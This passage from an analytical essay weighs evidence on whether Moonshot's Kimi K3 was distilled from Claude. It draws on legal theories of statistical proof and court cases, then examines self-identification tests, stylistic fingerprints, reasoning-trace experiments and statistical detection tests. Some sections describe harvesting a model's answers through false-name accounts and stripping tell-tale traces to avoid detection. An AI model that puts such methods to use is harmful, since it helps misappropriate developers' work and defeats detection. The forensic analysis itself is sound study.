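- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening which became a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of them caused an accident.
- A red taxi crashed four blocks further on shortly afterwards, with a driver who appeared drunk. His drunkenness would explain both accidents.

Thomson argues that a jury relying on market share alone is right only by luck. She does not claim that causal evidence is always stronger, since a witness may be unreliable and a market share may support a higher probability. In another of her examples, two men independently fire shotguns at an enemy, one with 95 pellets and the other with 5, and a single pellet kills him. She is reluctant to convict the first man of murder, although the probability that he fired the fatal pellet is 95 percent. In her view, causally connected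 evidence gives a jury something like a guarantee, and the more harm a mistaken verdict would do, the surer the jury must be that it has one.

Suppose four in five developers distil. Thomson would object that this figure has no causal connection to the accused developer. An accuser might reply that it does, because the competition that drove the others to distil also acted on this one. Thomson does accept some statistics for this kind of reason. If the racial composition of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, that suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire a particular applicant. But that intention is specific to the employer on trial, whereas competition acts on every developer, including the one in five that does not distil. Competition therefore cannot explain why the accused would be among the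 four that do. An order from the developer's managers to collect Claude's answers would have the causal connection Thomson requires, and so would a trace that distillation had left in the developer's model.

#### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a property called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. In their lottery example, someone who concludes that their ticket lost based only on the million-to-one odds would conclude the same if it had won. Someone who checked the numbers in a newspaper would probably have noticed a win. The belief based on the newspaper is therefore sensitive, even if the chance of a misprint makes it exactly as likely to be wrong as the belief based on the odds.

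A finding against Blue Bus based on its market share is insensitive to whether its bus caused the accident, because the company would still own 70 percent of the buses if a competitor's bus had caused it. An accusation based on the rate of distillation has the same defect. If the named developer had not distilled, most of the others still would have, and the accuser would still have accused it. By contrast, the test from the earlier example would have had a 90 percent chance of giving a negative result for a developer that had not distilled.

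One honest spectator barely changes the figures for a stadium, but in an industry of five developers, one that refrains can lower the share that used the technique from 80 to 60 percent. An accusation based on that share might therefore seem to depend on what the accused developer did. But the accuser can't count four out of five without first deciding whether the accused is one of the four. If the accuser calculates the rate from the other developers only, the accused developer's conduct does not affect it.

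Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether a parent would want their children to live under a criminal justice system that convicts only on philosophically better evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system. Their legal argument is about incentives. If 98 percent of the people in a stadium sneaked in and courts convict on that figure, a visitor deciding whether to buy a ticket knows he will be convicted whether or not he buys one, so he may as well sneak in.

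In the payoff table from the first section, a developer whose rival refrains gets 7 by distilling and 5 by refraining. Suppose a government fines every developer in the group 3 units because most of them distil. The payoffs fall to 4 and 2, so distilling is still the better choice. If the government fines only the developers it can show have distilled, the payoffs are 4 and 5, and refraining is better. The same is true when the rival distils. Sanctions based on the industry's base rate would therefore punish developers that refrain and give them no reason to keep refraining.

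Some who distrust bare statistics also criticize sensitivity. Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about safety, which roughly means that a finding could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him and doubt that safety is as valuable as he claims. The base rate does badly by either measure, since one developer in five refrains from using the technique and the accuser could easily have named one of them.

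#### Why a high probability might be enough

The opposing view is that a court that would accept an 80 percent probability based on a witness should accept the same probability based on a statistic. In 100 accidents like the one in Blue Bus, a court that always finds against the company is wrong 30 times, and a court that never does, because it refuses to use the statistic, is wrong 70 times. Testimony is statistical evidence too, in the sense that courts trust witnesses because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck finds Thomson's main argument unconvincing and thinks she is probably mistaken, although he is far from sure. Enoch and colleagues concede that their account gives courts no reason to trust statistics less than witnesses where incentives are not at stake or other benefits outweigh them.

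Accusing all 20 developers would be wrong 4 times, while accusing none would miss the 16 that used the technique. If the two errors were equally harmful, accusing everyone would be better. Accusing no one becomes better once a false accusation does more than four times as much harm as missing a developer that used the technique.

This reply is right about how confident a reader should be. Someone who knows only that four in five developers distil should put the probability for each of them at 80 percent, and neither Thomson's argument nor the sensitivity account lowers that number. But the rate is a bad reason to name one developer, since the accuser could truthfully say the same of any of the others. The rate is also much less certain than in the puzzles. Enoch and colleagues assume that the statistics use the right reference class, and Thomson chose her examples so that nobody would dispute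 the figures. In a dispute about AI developers, the estimated rate can double depending on which companies the investigator includes and how distillation is defined.

### How courts have dealt with equal opportunity

Copyright law has to separate copying from coincidence, independent creation and borrowing from a shared source. Without direct evidence, a plaintiff can try to prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share similarities that suggest copying. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the plaintiff claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken part of "Stairway to Heaven" from an earlier song, "Taurus". The guitarist Jimmy Page admitted owning an album that contained "Taurus" but denied knowing the song. The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus", but that its original elements were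 not similar to "Stairway to Heaven" in the way the law requires, so Led Zeppelin won despite the finding of access.

The plaintiff wanted the trial judge to instruct the jury on the inverse ratio rule, under which strong proof of access lowers how much similarity a plaintiff must show. The Ninth Circuit had applied that rule on and off since 1977 and abolished it in this case. The judges reasoned that the rule, taken to its logical conclusion, would allow complete access to prove infringement without any similarity. They added that services like YouTube, Netflix and Spotify have made access easy to establish, because a plaintiff need only show that the work is available on demand. The rule also gave the owners of the most popular works an unfair advantage. Under the decision, access can still serve as circumstantial evidence of copying.

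The claim that the inverse ratio rule "defies logic" is slightly too strong, at least where the only issue is whether somebody copied. Under Bayes' rule, a higher starting probability does reduce the evidence needed to reach a given conclusion. Reaching 80 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 6 from a starting probability of 40 percent, and 76 from 5 percent. Proof of access can justify the higher starting probability when most people lack access. When nearly everyone has access, the starting probability is the same for every defendant, and they can be distinguished only by the similarities. A rule like this would be especially unfair in disputes over distillation, because the developer of the most widely used model would need the least evidence against any competitor.

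This problem arises in antitrust cases when competitors behave alike and a plaintiff alleges a secret agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies that controlled about 90 percent of local service. The subscribers alleged that the companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories and to obstruct new competitors, with whom a 1996 law required them to share their networks. They relied mainly on the fact that all the companies had behaved this way. But each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, whether or not the others did. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the subscribers had not alleged enough for the case to proceed, because parallel conduct is just as consistent with companies responding independently to the same market as with conspiracy.

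Antitrust lawyers use the term "plus factors" for additional facts that suggest an agreement, such as behaviour that would be against a company's interests if it were acting alone. The appeals court had ruled that plaintiffs need not include plus factors in a complaint that alleges parallel conduct, and the Supreme Court reversed its decision. Both sides accepted, for example, that a complex and unprecedented pricing change would suggest agreement if several competitors made it at the same moment for no other discernible reason. The Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggested a conspiracy before the expensive stage of gathering evidence could begin, but they did not have to prove that a conspiracy was probable.

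The test *Twombly* applied to a hidden agreement also works for the Kimi dispute, where the hidden act is the use of a particular teacher. One would expect good results and a policy of secrecy both from a developer that distilled and from a capable one that did not. The equivalent of a plus factor would be something a developer working independently would be unlikely to do, such as run a large, expensive operation to collect answers in a form suited only to training.

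A court can also assign responsibility without identifying who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman who had developed a tumour sued makers of DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, which her mother had taken. About 200 companies had made it from the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue makers that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, rather than the whole, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. The court refused to treat the makers as conspirators merely because they had copied each other's methods of testing and promotion, since companies in any industry do that.

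If the plaintiff won the $1 million she was seeking, a company with 10 percent of the market would pay $100,000, even though there was a 90 percent chance that another company had made the pills. Over many such lawsuits, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. Three of the seven judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. They also objected that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share, and the Supreme Court of California later had to consider whether 10 percent of national sales was enough.

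*Sindell* offers little support for an accusation against a single AI developer. The companies had all sold DES, and the only missing fact was which company's pills had harmed which person. In a dispute about distillation, the missing fact is whether the developer distilled a model at all. The majority decided that a negligent industry should bear the cost instead of an innocent victim, without finding that any particular company had made the pills. Anthropic could similarly tighten identity checks for all its customers without deciding which of them had distilled Claude.

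### When access does point to one developer

Unequal access helps identify which developer used a technique. Suppose exactly one of the four developers distilled a model that was available only to a small group of testers. There is a 90 percent chance that developer A had access and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. A developer with access had a 50 percent chance of distilling the model. Before we account for the fact that exactly one developer did it, the chance is therefore 45 percent for A and 5 percent for each of the others. The probability that only A distilled the model is 0.45 × 0.95³, or 0.386. For each of the others, it is 0.05 × 0.55 × 0.95², or 0.025. Given that exactly one developer did it, the probability that it was A is 0.386 / (0.386 + 3 × 0.025), or about 84 percent. With equal access, it would have been 25 percent.

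Proof that Moonshot had access to Fable before its public release on 1 July would be stronger evidence against the company than proof that it had access to Claude in general. Many companies could use some version of Claude through proxy services, but far fewer people had used Fable before the restrictions of 12 June. Showing that Moonshot was among them would distinguish it from most of its rivals, but it would not show that the company trained on what it obtained.

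A developer's effort can be evidence that it used a technique, even when every developer had the opportunity. Any developer could pay for thousands of accounts under false names, but one that has no use for the answers has little reason to. Suppose 60 percent of the developers that distil run such a network, and 20 percent of those that don't distil run one for other purposes, such as serving Claude's answers to their own customers. Running the network would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of distillation, while the ability to build one would still have a ratio of 1 because every developer has it.

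Lack of access can clear a developer completely. In *Sindell*, one defendant left the case after showing that it had not made DES until after the plaintiff was born. The effect on the remaining suspects depends on what the investigator knows about how many developers used the technique. If exactly one of four developers used it and one proves that it could not have, the probability for each of the others rises from 25 to 33 percent. If each of the four had an independent 50 percent chance of using it, clearing one leaves the others at 50 percent.

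Randy Xian's objection that Moonshot had too little time with Fable is a partial defence of this kind. It would be complete if Moonshot could show that nobody working for it had obtained Fable's answers before July and that K3's training was finished by then. The accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 would then fail, regardless of how many of its rivals distil American models. This evidence would not rule out that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an older Claude model.

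## Traces of one model in another model's answers

If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from any Claude model, K3's answers may show it. Distillation makes every token of the teacher's answer more probable, including tokens that have nothing to do with the skill the developer wanted. A student model that learns algebra from Claude's solutions also learns how Claude begins a solution, which words it uses often and where it makes mistakes. Unlike opportunity and motive, such traces result from what the developer did.

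An outsider can ask the model who made it, count its favoured words, or compare its mistakes with those of the suspected teacher. If the developer has published the weights, an outsider can also measure how well the model predicts the teacher's text. Each result is stronger evidence the less often a model with no connection to the teacher would produce it.

### Why shared errors prove more than shared right answers

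Unrelated models often agree on right answers because the answers are right. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model unrelated to the teacher answers 90 percent of the questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Suppose also that a distilled student is right on 95 percent of the questions the teacher got right and repeats the teacher's errors half the time. A shared right answer has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06, in favor of distillation. An unrelated model has only a 3.3 percent chance of picking the same wrong option as the teacher, so a shared error has a ratio of 15. It takes about fifty shared right answers to provide as much evidence of distillation as one shared error.

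An investigator also has to count the teacher's errors that the student did not repeat. Each unrepeated error in this example has a ratio of about 0.52, so four of them roughly cancel one shared error. Some errors are also easy to make independently. If half of all unrelated models get a question wrong, and nine in ten of those choose the same tempting option, then 45 percent of unrelated models share that error. The ratio for sharing it falls to 50/45, or about 1.1.

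Autodesk, which makes the design software AutoCAD, sued ZWSoft in 2014, first in The Hague and then in California, and used errors of this kind as evidence. ZWSoft had built its earlier products on code licensed from a third party, and in 2012 it announced ZWCAD+, which it said it had written itself. Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD+ contained two of AutoCAD's bugs. When a user tried to colour in a drawing of a clover and flower petals from a point some distance away, both programs coloured the petals but not the clover. Both also failed to trim certain lines where two overlapping shapes had similar radiuses. Autodesk argued in its complaint, quoted by Digital Engineering 24/7, that neither coincidence nor "similar programming logic" could explain the duplication.

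Two teams that solve the same problem well may write similar code, but they have no reason to make the same mistake with the clover. The shared mistake would be weaker evidence if both companies had licensed the faulty routine from the same supplier, or if a standard textbook method produced it.

ZWSoft denied copying and announced that the Dutch court had found no infringement and refused a sales ban. Autodesk replied that the ruling came from a preliminary hearing. In *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the American case. The judge had to assume at that stage that Autodesk's allegations were true, so he found the claim plausible without finding that anyone had copied. His order describes both bugs, but the circumstantial evidence he singled out was ZWSoft's marketing, which advertised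 a working environment "almost identical to AutoCAD". The companies settled six months later. According to Autodesk (2015), ZWSoft had discovered that an employee had improperly used AutoCAD's intellectual property, and agreed to withdraw ZWCAD+ from all markets.

Another court went further, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). It gave two competing products identical test materials, and their outputs agreed closely, including shared patterns of misidentification. The court held that this was enough to infer that the defendant had used the plaintiff's algorithm and training data.

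For language models, the closest equivalent would be a wrong answer to an obscure question, or an invented book title, that Claude and K3 share and other models do not. Most of the public discussion of K3 has concerned names and style, but one observation comes closer to a shared error. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, quotes the researcher Jan Betley, who reported that Claude and K3 both gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst when the question concerned investing in Anthropic. K3's Chinese developer has no obvious reason to teach its model to favour Anthropic. But the observation means little until someone puts the same questions to other models, since any model trained on a lot of favourable news about Anthropic might do the same.

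### What a model calls itself

Self-identification is the easiest trace to look for, but many models sometimes get it wrong. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports a survey of 190 models in eight languages, with no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its answers. Suppose 60 percent is also the rate for models never trained on Claude's answers. Even if every model distilled from Claude gave a wrong name at least once, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

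Which wrong name a model gives, and how consistently, matters more than how often it misnames itself. A model called Perceptron Mk1 misnamed itself in 88 percent of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common one accounted for less than half of the errors. When Moonshot's Kimi models K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100 percent of the time. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models in March 2026, found that K2.5 named another model in 39 percent of its answers, the second-highest rate. Kimi models were therefore calling themselves Claude months before the public could use Fable.

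Users noticed the same habit in K3 within days of its launch. On 17 July, researchers tested it with Personascope, a tool for measuring which character a model adopts. They left the system prompt empty and asked K3 directly who it was. K3 answered Kimi six times out of ten and Claude four times. None of the other six models they tested, which included GLM-5.2, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3, gave another model's name. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi ten times out of ten, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers under four conditions.

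The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. A hidden instruction to the model about its name would be enough, without any change to the model's parameters. A company that hosts a model can also add instructions that cause it to give a false identity. The survey of 190 models excluded services that appeared to insert hidden text, but Claude Opus 4.8 still misnamed itself significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own. Anyone who downloaded K3 after 27 July can run it without Moonshot's servers, so later tests on those files are more informative than either July result.

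Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked more questions and compared the answers with those of other models. Reportedly, 7 of K3's 48 answers identified it as Claude, compared with none of 48 from a Qwen model and none of 48 from a GPT model. Most of the seven came from a single phrasing, which makes an overall rate such as 15 percent hard to interpret. If an investigator asked six questions eight times each and all seven of these answers came from one question, the rate would be 88 percent for that question and zero for the other five. The overall rate would then depend on which questions the investigator included.

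Programmers request a particular version of Claude with a dated identifier, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Greenblatt's most specific finding is that K3 produced identifiers of this kind when he wrote the beginning of its answer and let it continue. The real Claude models do not use them to describe themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's ordinary statements about who it is. They would appear in labelled records of requests to Claude and in datasets that list which model wrote each answer.

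But Anthropic's public documentation also contains the identifiers, as do many published programs that call Claude. A model that has read enough of these could complete the string without having seen any collected answers. If that were the explanation, K3 should produce OpenAI's identifiers in the same way, because they are also common in published programs. K3 reportedly did this only for Claude, which favours the labelled-data explanation. The date in the example is 1 November 2025, eight months before Fable's public release, so the identifier points to an older Claude model and doesn't support the accusation about Fable.

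Claude's own answers show that a wrong name can be misleading. Kilo, a company that sells coding tools, collected reports from users who asked Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese what it was and were told it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Anyone who treats K3's answers as proof of distillation would have to conclude that Anthropic distilled Qwen. Kilo rejects that conclusion because a real trace of distillation would probably appear every time, whereas these answers varied between runs and languages. That test would also clear K3, and it is too strict because training only changes how probable an answer is.

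The language of the question is a better guide. In the survey of 190 models, Opus 4.8 misnamed itself only when asked in Chinese, and Chinese web pages about AI assistants are more likely to discuss Qwen or DeepSeek than Claude. Kimi models call themselves Claude in English, where ChatGPT would be the more obvious name to pick up from the web. But Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to say ChatGPT, a well-known and embarrassing mistake by earlier open-weight models. Greenblatt found that when K3's written reasoning mentions a company it should avoid claiming as its creator, it names OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. If training suppressed the most common wrong name, Claude could be the next most common.

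A developer that distils deliberately can also replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in the answers before training. Moonshot's defenders cite this as a reason to doubt that K3's mistakes came from a planned campaign. This supports the company only modestly, because a large collection of answers is hard to clean completely.

### Favoured words

A model's style is harder to remove than its name because it runs through the whole text. Sam Paech, a developer who tests models' creative writing, made an early comparison of models' styles in 2025. He listed the words and phrases that each model uses far more often than people do, then used a biologists' method for drawing family trees to group the models by how much their lists overlapped. DeepSeek's first R1 resembled OpenAI's models, but the May 2025 version, R1-0528, resembled Google's Gemini. Paech suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched from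 training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's.

Comparing two versions from the same developer was a good idea because habits that both got from DeepSeek's staff and data can't explain the change between them. But a family tree places every model next to some neighbour, so R1-0528 would have had one even if it had no relatives among the models tested. The comparison would be stronger if Paech had also known how close two models usually are when neither has learned from the other.

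The Personascope researchers used writing style to test why K3 claims to be Claude. If K3 had learned Claude as a separate character, telling it "You are Claude" should make it write more like Claude. They gave models scenarios that rewarded lying and counted writing habits that distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.2, such as opening with a promise of honesty ("I want to be direct with you"). The table gives the percentage of answers with each habit.

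| Feature | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 told it is Claude | K3 | K3 told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty preface | 88 | 0 | 12 | 42 | 11 | 11 |
| "genuinely" | 92 | 37 | 28 | 69 | 56 | 48 |
| Em dash | 0 | 92 | 54 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

GLM-5.2 changed considerably, though partly towards a caricature. The share of its answers containing "I appreciate" rose from 11 to 61 percent, while Sonnet used the phrase in only 1 percent. K3 hardly changed. When the researchers asked its name, it gave the one it had been assigned in only five of ten answers, whereas most models accepted most of the names they were given.

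K3 may therefore have learned little more than Claude's name. Or Claude's text may have blended into K3's normal style so thoroughly that no separate character remained, but then that style should resemble Claude's. K3 used the honesty preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet, and it used em dashes like GPT-5.2. Only its use of "genuinely" fell between Sonnet's and GPT-5.2's. These figures are evidence against K3 having absorbed Sonnet's manner wholesale. They are weaker evidence about Opus or Fable, which the researchers did not test, and they rest on a few phrases that the researchers chose by hand. A developer could also have its own model rewrite a teacher's answers before training, which would keep the content but remove much of the style.

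### How K3 responds to Claude's reasoning

Some habits may appear only when the text so far resembles what the student saw in training. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol that they could use for comparison. They took 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, half of them in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each problem, they placed the first 1 percent of Claude's trace at the start of K3's reasoning. In the printed examples, this is fewer than ten tokens, such as "This is a known". K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its entire visible answer.

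The researchers compared the first 100 tokens of Claude's answer with K3's and scored the overlap in sequences of one, two and three tokens. They drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, kept the closest answer in each batch, and averaged the results, so the scores reflect how closely K3 can match Claude over several attempts. They used Thinking Machines' Inkling as a control model, and repeated the experiment with K3 and Inkling supplying openings to each other. The table shows the overlap without and with the borrowed opening.

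| Model tested | Opening and reference answer from | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

K3's answers moved towards Claude's on 29 of the 30 problems. The rise of 0.15 on STEM problems has a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a difference at least this large would appear in about 2 of every 100,000 experiments if the opening had no effect. Inkling showed no comparable change. Neither model moved significantly towards the other after the researchers corrected for making eight comparisons, so borrowing an opening does not always make a model's answers more like those of the model it came from.

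An opening of a few words from Claude's reasoning clearly changes how K3 answers, which is the most striking of the published resemblances. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless state that their analysis cannot establish distillation, and some of the results are reasons for caution. Without the opening, K3's answers overlapped less with Claude's than Inkling's did. In several of the printed examples, the opening switched K3 from compact prose to headings and bullet points, which Claude uses but so do many other assistants. On STEM problems, K3's answers overlapped more with Inkling's than with Claude's, with or without an opening, although scores against different reference models are not strictly comparable. K3 may have two styles of answering, one of which resembles Claude's, while Inkling may have only one. K3 could have learned the Claude-like style from Claude or from any other source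 that formats its answers in the same way.

The researchers also measured how well different models predict Claude's text. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity would be about 2.5, as if the model had been choosing among two or three equally likely tokens each time. A student should find its teacher's text unusually easy to predict, because training raised exactly these probabilities.

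K3 and GLM-5.2 predicted the reasoning of Opus and Sol much better than Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. But a larger or better model tends to predict all text more easily, and K3 is very large. Most of the models also predicted other models' reasoning better than their own, so low perplexity is a poor sign that one model descends from another. Panfilov and colleagues call perplexity a coarse measure and warn that differences in how companies host the models may have affected the scores.

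K3 had not memorised the traces either. Given only the problem, it would have needed around 10¹⁰ attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage of Claude's reasoning. Claude's visible answers were easier to reproduce. With the 1 percent opening, K3 needed about 400,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed more than 10¹⁴. Needing 400,000 attempts is far from recitation, but the large gap between the models fits the shift in style.

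K3's reasoning also bears some resemblance to that of OpenAI's model, Sol, which complicates the comparison with Claude. In a separate test on 90 mathematics and programming problems, the researchers trained a classifier to tell K3's reasoning from that of Opus and Sol. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random pair of traces in the right order, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When K3 wrote its reasoning without a supplied opening, the classifier scored 0.99 for K3 against Opus and 0.97 against Sol, so K3's reasoning was easy to tell from both but slightly closer to Sol's. K3 and Sol shared 12 of their 40 most characteristic words and phrases, such as "perhaps" and "likely", while K3 and Opus shared none. When the researchers started K3's reasoning with four words of Claude's, K3 and Opus shared 12. Greenblatt also found that K3 talks about its values like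 Claude but reasons more like OpenAI's models. Anyone who treats the resemblance to Claude as proof of distillation therefore has to explain the resemblance to Sol too. Moonshot may have distilled both models, or both resemblances may have an innocent cause.

### Innocent explanations for resemblance

K3 could have picked up Claude's habits from the public web, where people post many of Claude's answers. If so, other developers' models trained on web pages from the same months should show the same traces. Moonshot could help settle this by letting outsiders examine a version of K3 from before it learned to answer as an assistant. Models learn from web text mostly in that early stage, and from collected questions and answers mostly later. If the early version already responded to Claude's reasoning as strongly as the finished model, the web would be the more likely source. A trace of something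 Claude wrote only in private conversations would be evidence that K3 was trained on collected answers.

Moonshot might also have bought Claude's answers from someone else. Datasets of Claude's outputs circulate on public repositories, often without a clear origin, and a supplier doesn't have to tell its customers which model wrote the answers it sells. Training on them would be distillation in the broad sense, but Moonshot could have done it without running a campaign against Anthropic. The text alone can't show which happened, because the answers would be the same whoever collected them. Contracts, payment records and account records could show it. Finding the same traces in models from the supplier's other customers would also suggest that the answers came from the supplier.

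The traces could also come from Moonshot's own older models. If K2.5 wrote or selected some of K3's training data, it could have passed on the habit of calling itself Claude. The traces in K3 would then match the Claude models that existed when Moonshot trained K2.5. Distillation from Fable should leave habits that Fable has and older Claude models lack. The published comparisons used Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, so even a perfect match with those models would not prove the accusation about Fable.

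Finally, assistants resemble each other because their developers reward the same qualities. K3 almost never lied in the Personascope scenarios, but GPT-5.2 was just as honest as Claude. On seven of eight personality scales, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2 matched Sonnet almost as well. If a common assistant style explains the resemblance, K3 should be about as close to OpenAI's models as to Claude. To rule out this explanation, an investigator has to use features on which Claude differs from its other competitors. The honesty preface is one such feature, and K3 did not resemble Claude on it.

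### Counting models instead of answers

All of these comparisons depend on a small number of control models. Greenblatt's two reference models each gave 48 answers and never claimed to be Claude. That is good evidence about those two models. If either one claimed to be Claude in more than 6 percent of its answers to these questions, the chance of seeing no such claim in 48 answers would be less than 5 percent. But the false positive rate concerns all models that have not been trained on Claude's answers, and asking the same two models more questions would not show what a third model would do.

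The difference is large enough to change a conclusion. Suppose the investigator starts by treating every false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable (a Beta(1,1) distribution). Two controls that test negative change this to Beta(1,3), with a mean of 25 percent. If every distilled model tests positive, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.25, or 4. An investigator who mistakes the 96 answers for 96 controls gets Beta(1,97), a false positive rate of about 1 percent and a likelihood ratio of 98. The table starts from a base rate of 20 percent.

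| Number of controls, all negative | Estimated false positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 12 | 75% |
| 40 | 2% | 42 | 91% |
| 96 | 1% | 98 | 96% |

The controls also have to be independent. Three Kimi models that share much of their training data are closer to one control than to three, and the same is true of several versions of Qwen. The survey of 190 models covers far fewer than 190 developers.

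The small p-values in the study by Panfilov and colleagues have the same limitation. They are based on differences across 15 problems in each group, so they show that Claude's opening would probably shift K3's answers on other problems of that kind. They do not show how many models that never learned from Claude would shift too. The researchers tried this experiment on only one such model, Inkling, and testing a hundred more problems would lower the p-values without adding another comparison model.

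Inkling is also an awkward control because Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data. If K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling may have learned a little from Claude indirectly, which would make the contrast with K3 smaller than it should be. The known link between Inkling and K2.5 also provides a way to check whether these tests can detect that one model learned from another. In the test on 90 problems, the classifier separated Inkling's reasoning from K2.5's almost perfectly, with scores of 0.98 to 1.00, even after Inkling received an opening from K2.5. The test therefore missed a publicly known connection, perhaps because later training had covered it up, so a developer's model can pass such a test and still have learned from the teacher.

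## Statistical tests of descent between models

A statistical test can put a number on how often a resemblance like K3's to Claude would appear in innocent models. Such a test has three parts:

- The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that the investigator tries to reject, usually that the developer trained the suspect model independently of the teacher.
- The statistic is a number that measures how closely the suspect matches the teacher.
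- The threshold is the value above which the investigator rejects the null hypothesis. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate.

Investigators set the threshold by running the test on models they know do not descend from the source model. Many tests also report a p-value, the probability that such a model would score at least as high as the model under investigation.

The probability that a flagged model is innocent depends partly on what share of the tested models are distilled, so neither the false positive rate nor the p-value is that probability. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of distilled models and 1 percent of the others. If 1,000 out of 2,000 models are distilled, it flags 900 of those and 10 innocent ones, so about 1 percent of the flagged models are innocent. If only 100 are distilled, it flags 90 of those and 19 innocent ones, so about 17 percent of the flagged models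 are innocent.

### Training comparison models

An investigator can train some undistilled models to learn how such models score. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, used a small Qwen model as the teacher and recorded its step-by-step reasoning on 500 questions. They trained 50 copies of a smaller Llama model to reproduce this reasoning and another 50 on the reference answers to the same questions. The training was otherwise the same. They then measured how well each copy predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token.

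For each question, the scores of the two groups form two overlapping bell curves, and a suspect's score has a likelihood ratio between them. Suppose the distilled models give the teacher's tokens an average log-probability of −1.0 and the independent models −1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. For a suspect that scores −1.05, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

((−1.05 + 1.2)² − (−1.05 + 1.0)²) / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.25

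This score is therefore e^0.25, or about 1.3, times as probable for a distilled model as for an independent one. A single question is very weak evidence, but an average of 0.25 over 500 questions adds up to 125. Taken literally, that would be a likelihood ratio of e^125, which nobody should believe, because it assumes that the questions are independent and that the bell curves are accurate far from their centres. Chen and Du avoid this problem by comparing the suspect's total with the totals of the 50 independent models:

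p = (1 + number of independent models that score at least as high) / 51

The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. Its weakness is that *p* can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, however closely the suspect matches the teacher. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 independent models.

The investigator also needs questions that the suspect's developer used in training, the teacher's reasoning on them, and access to the suspect. Anthropic could take the questions from its logs if it identified the right accounts, and it could compute K3's token probabilities from the published weights. The comparison models are a bigger obstacle, because Chen and Du assume that they were trained by the same procedure as the suspect. Outsiders do not know Moonshot's procedure, and K3 has roughly 900 times as many parameters as the models in this experiment.

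### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An investigator who can't train comparison models may be able to use an earlier model from the same developer. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much better the suspect predicts each possible teacher's text than its predecessor did:

score = *L*(predecessor) − *L*(suspect)

Here *L* is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on the teacher's text, so a lower *L* means better prediction. Suppose *L* falls from 0.95 to 0.75 on teacher A's text and from 0.75 to 0.65 on teacher B's. A is the more likely teacher because its score, the drop in *L*, is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for B. The suspect predicts B's text better only because that text is easier to predict.

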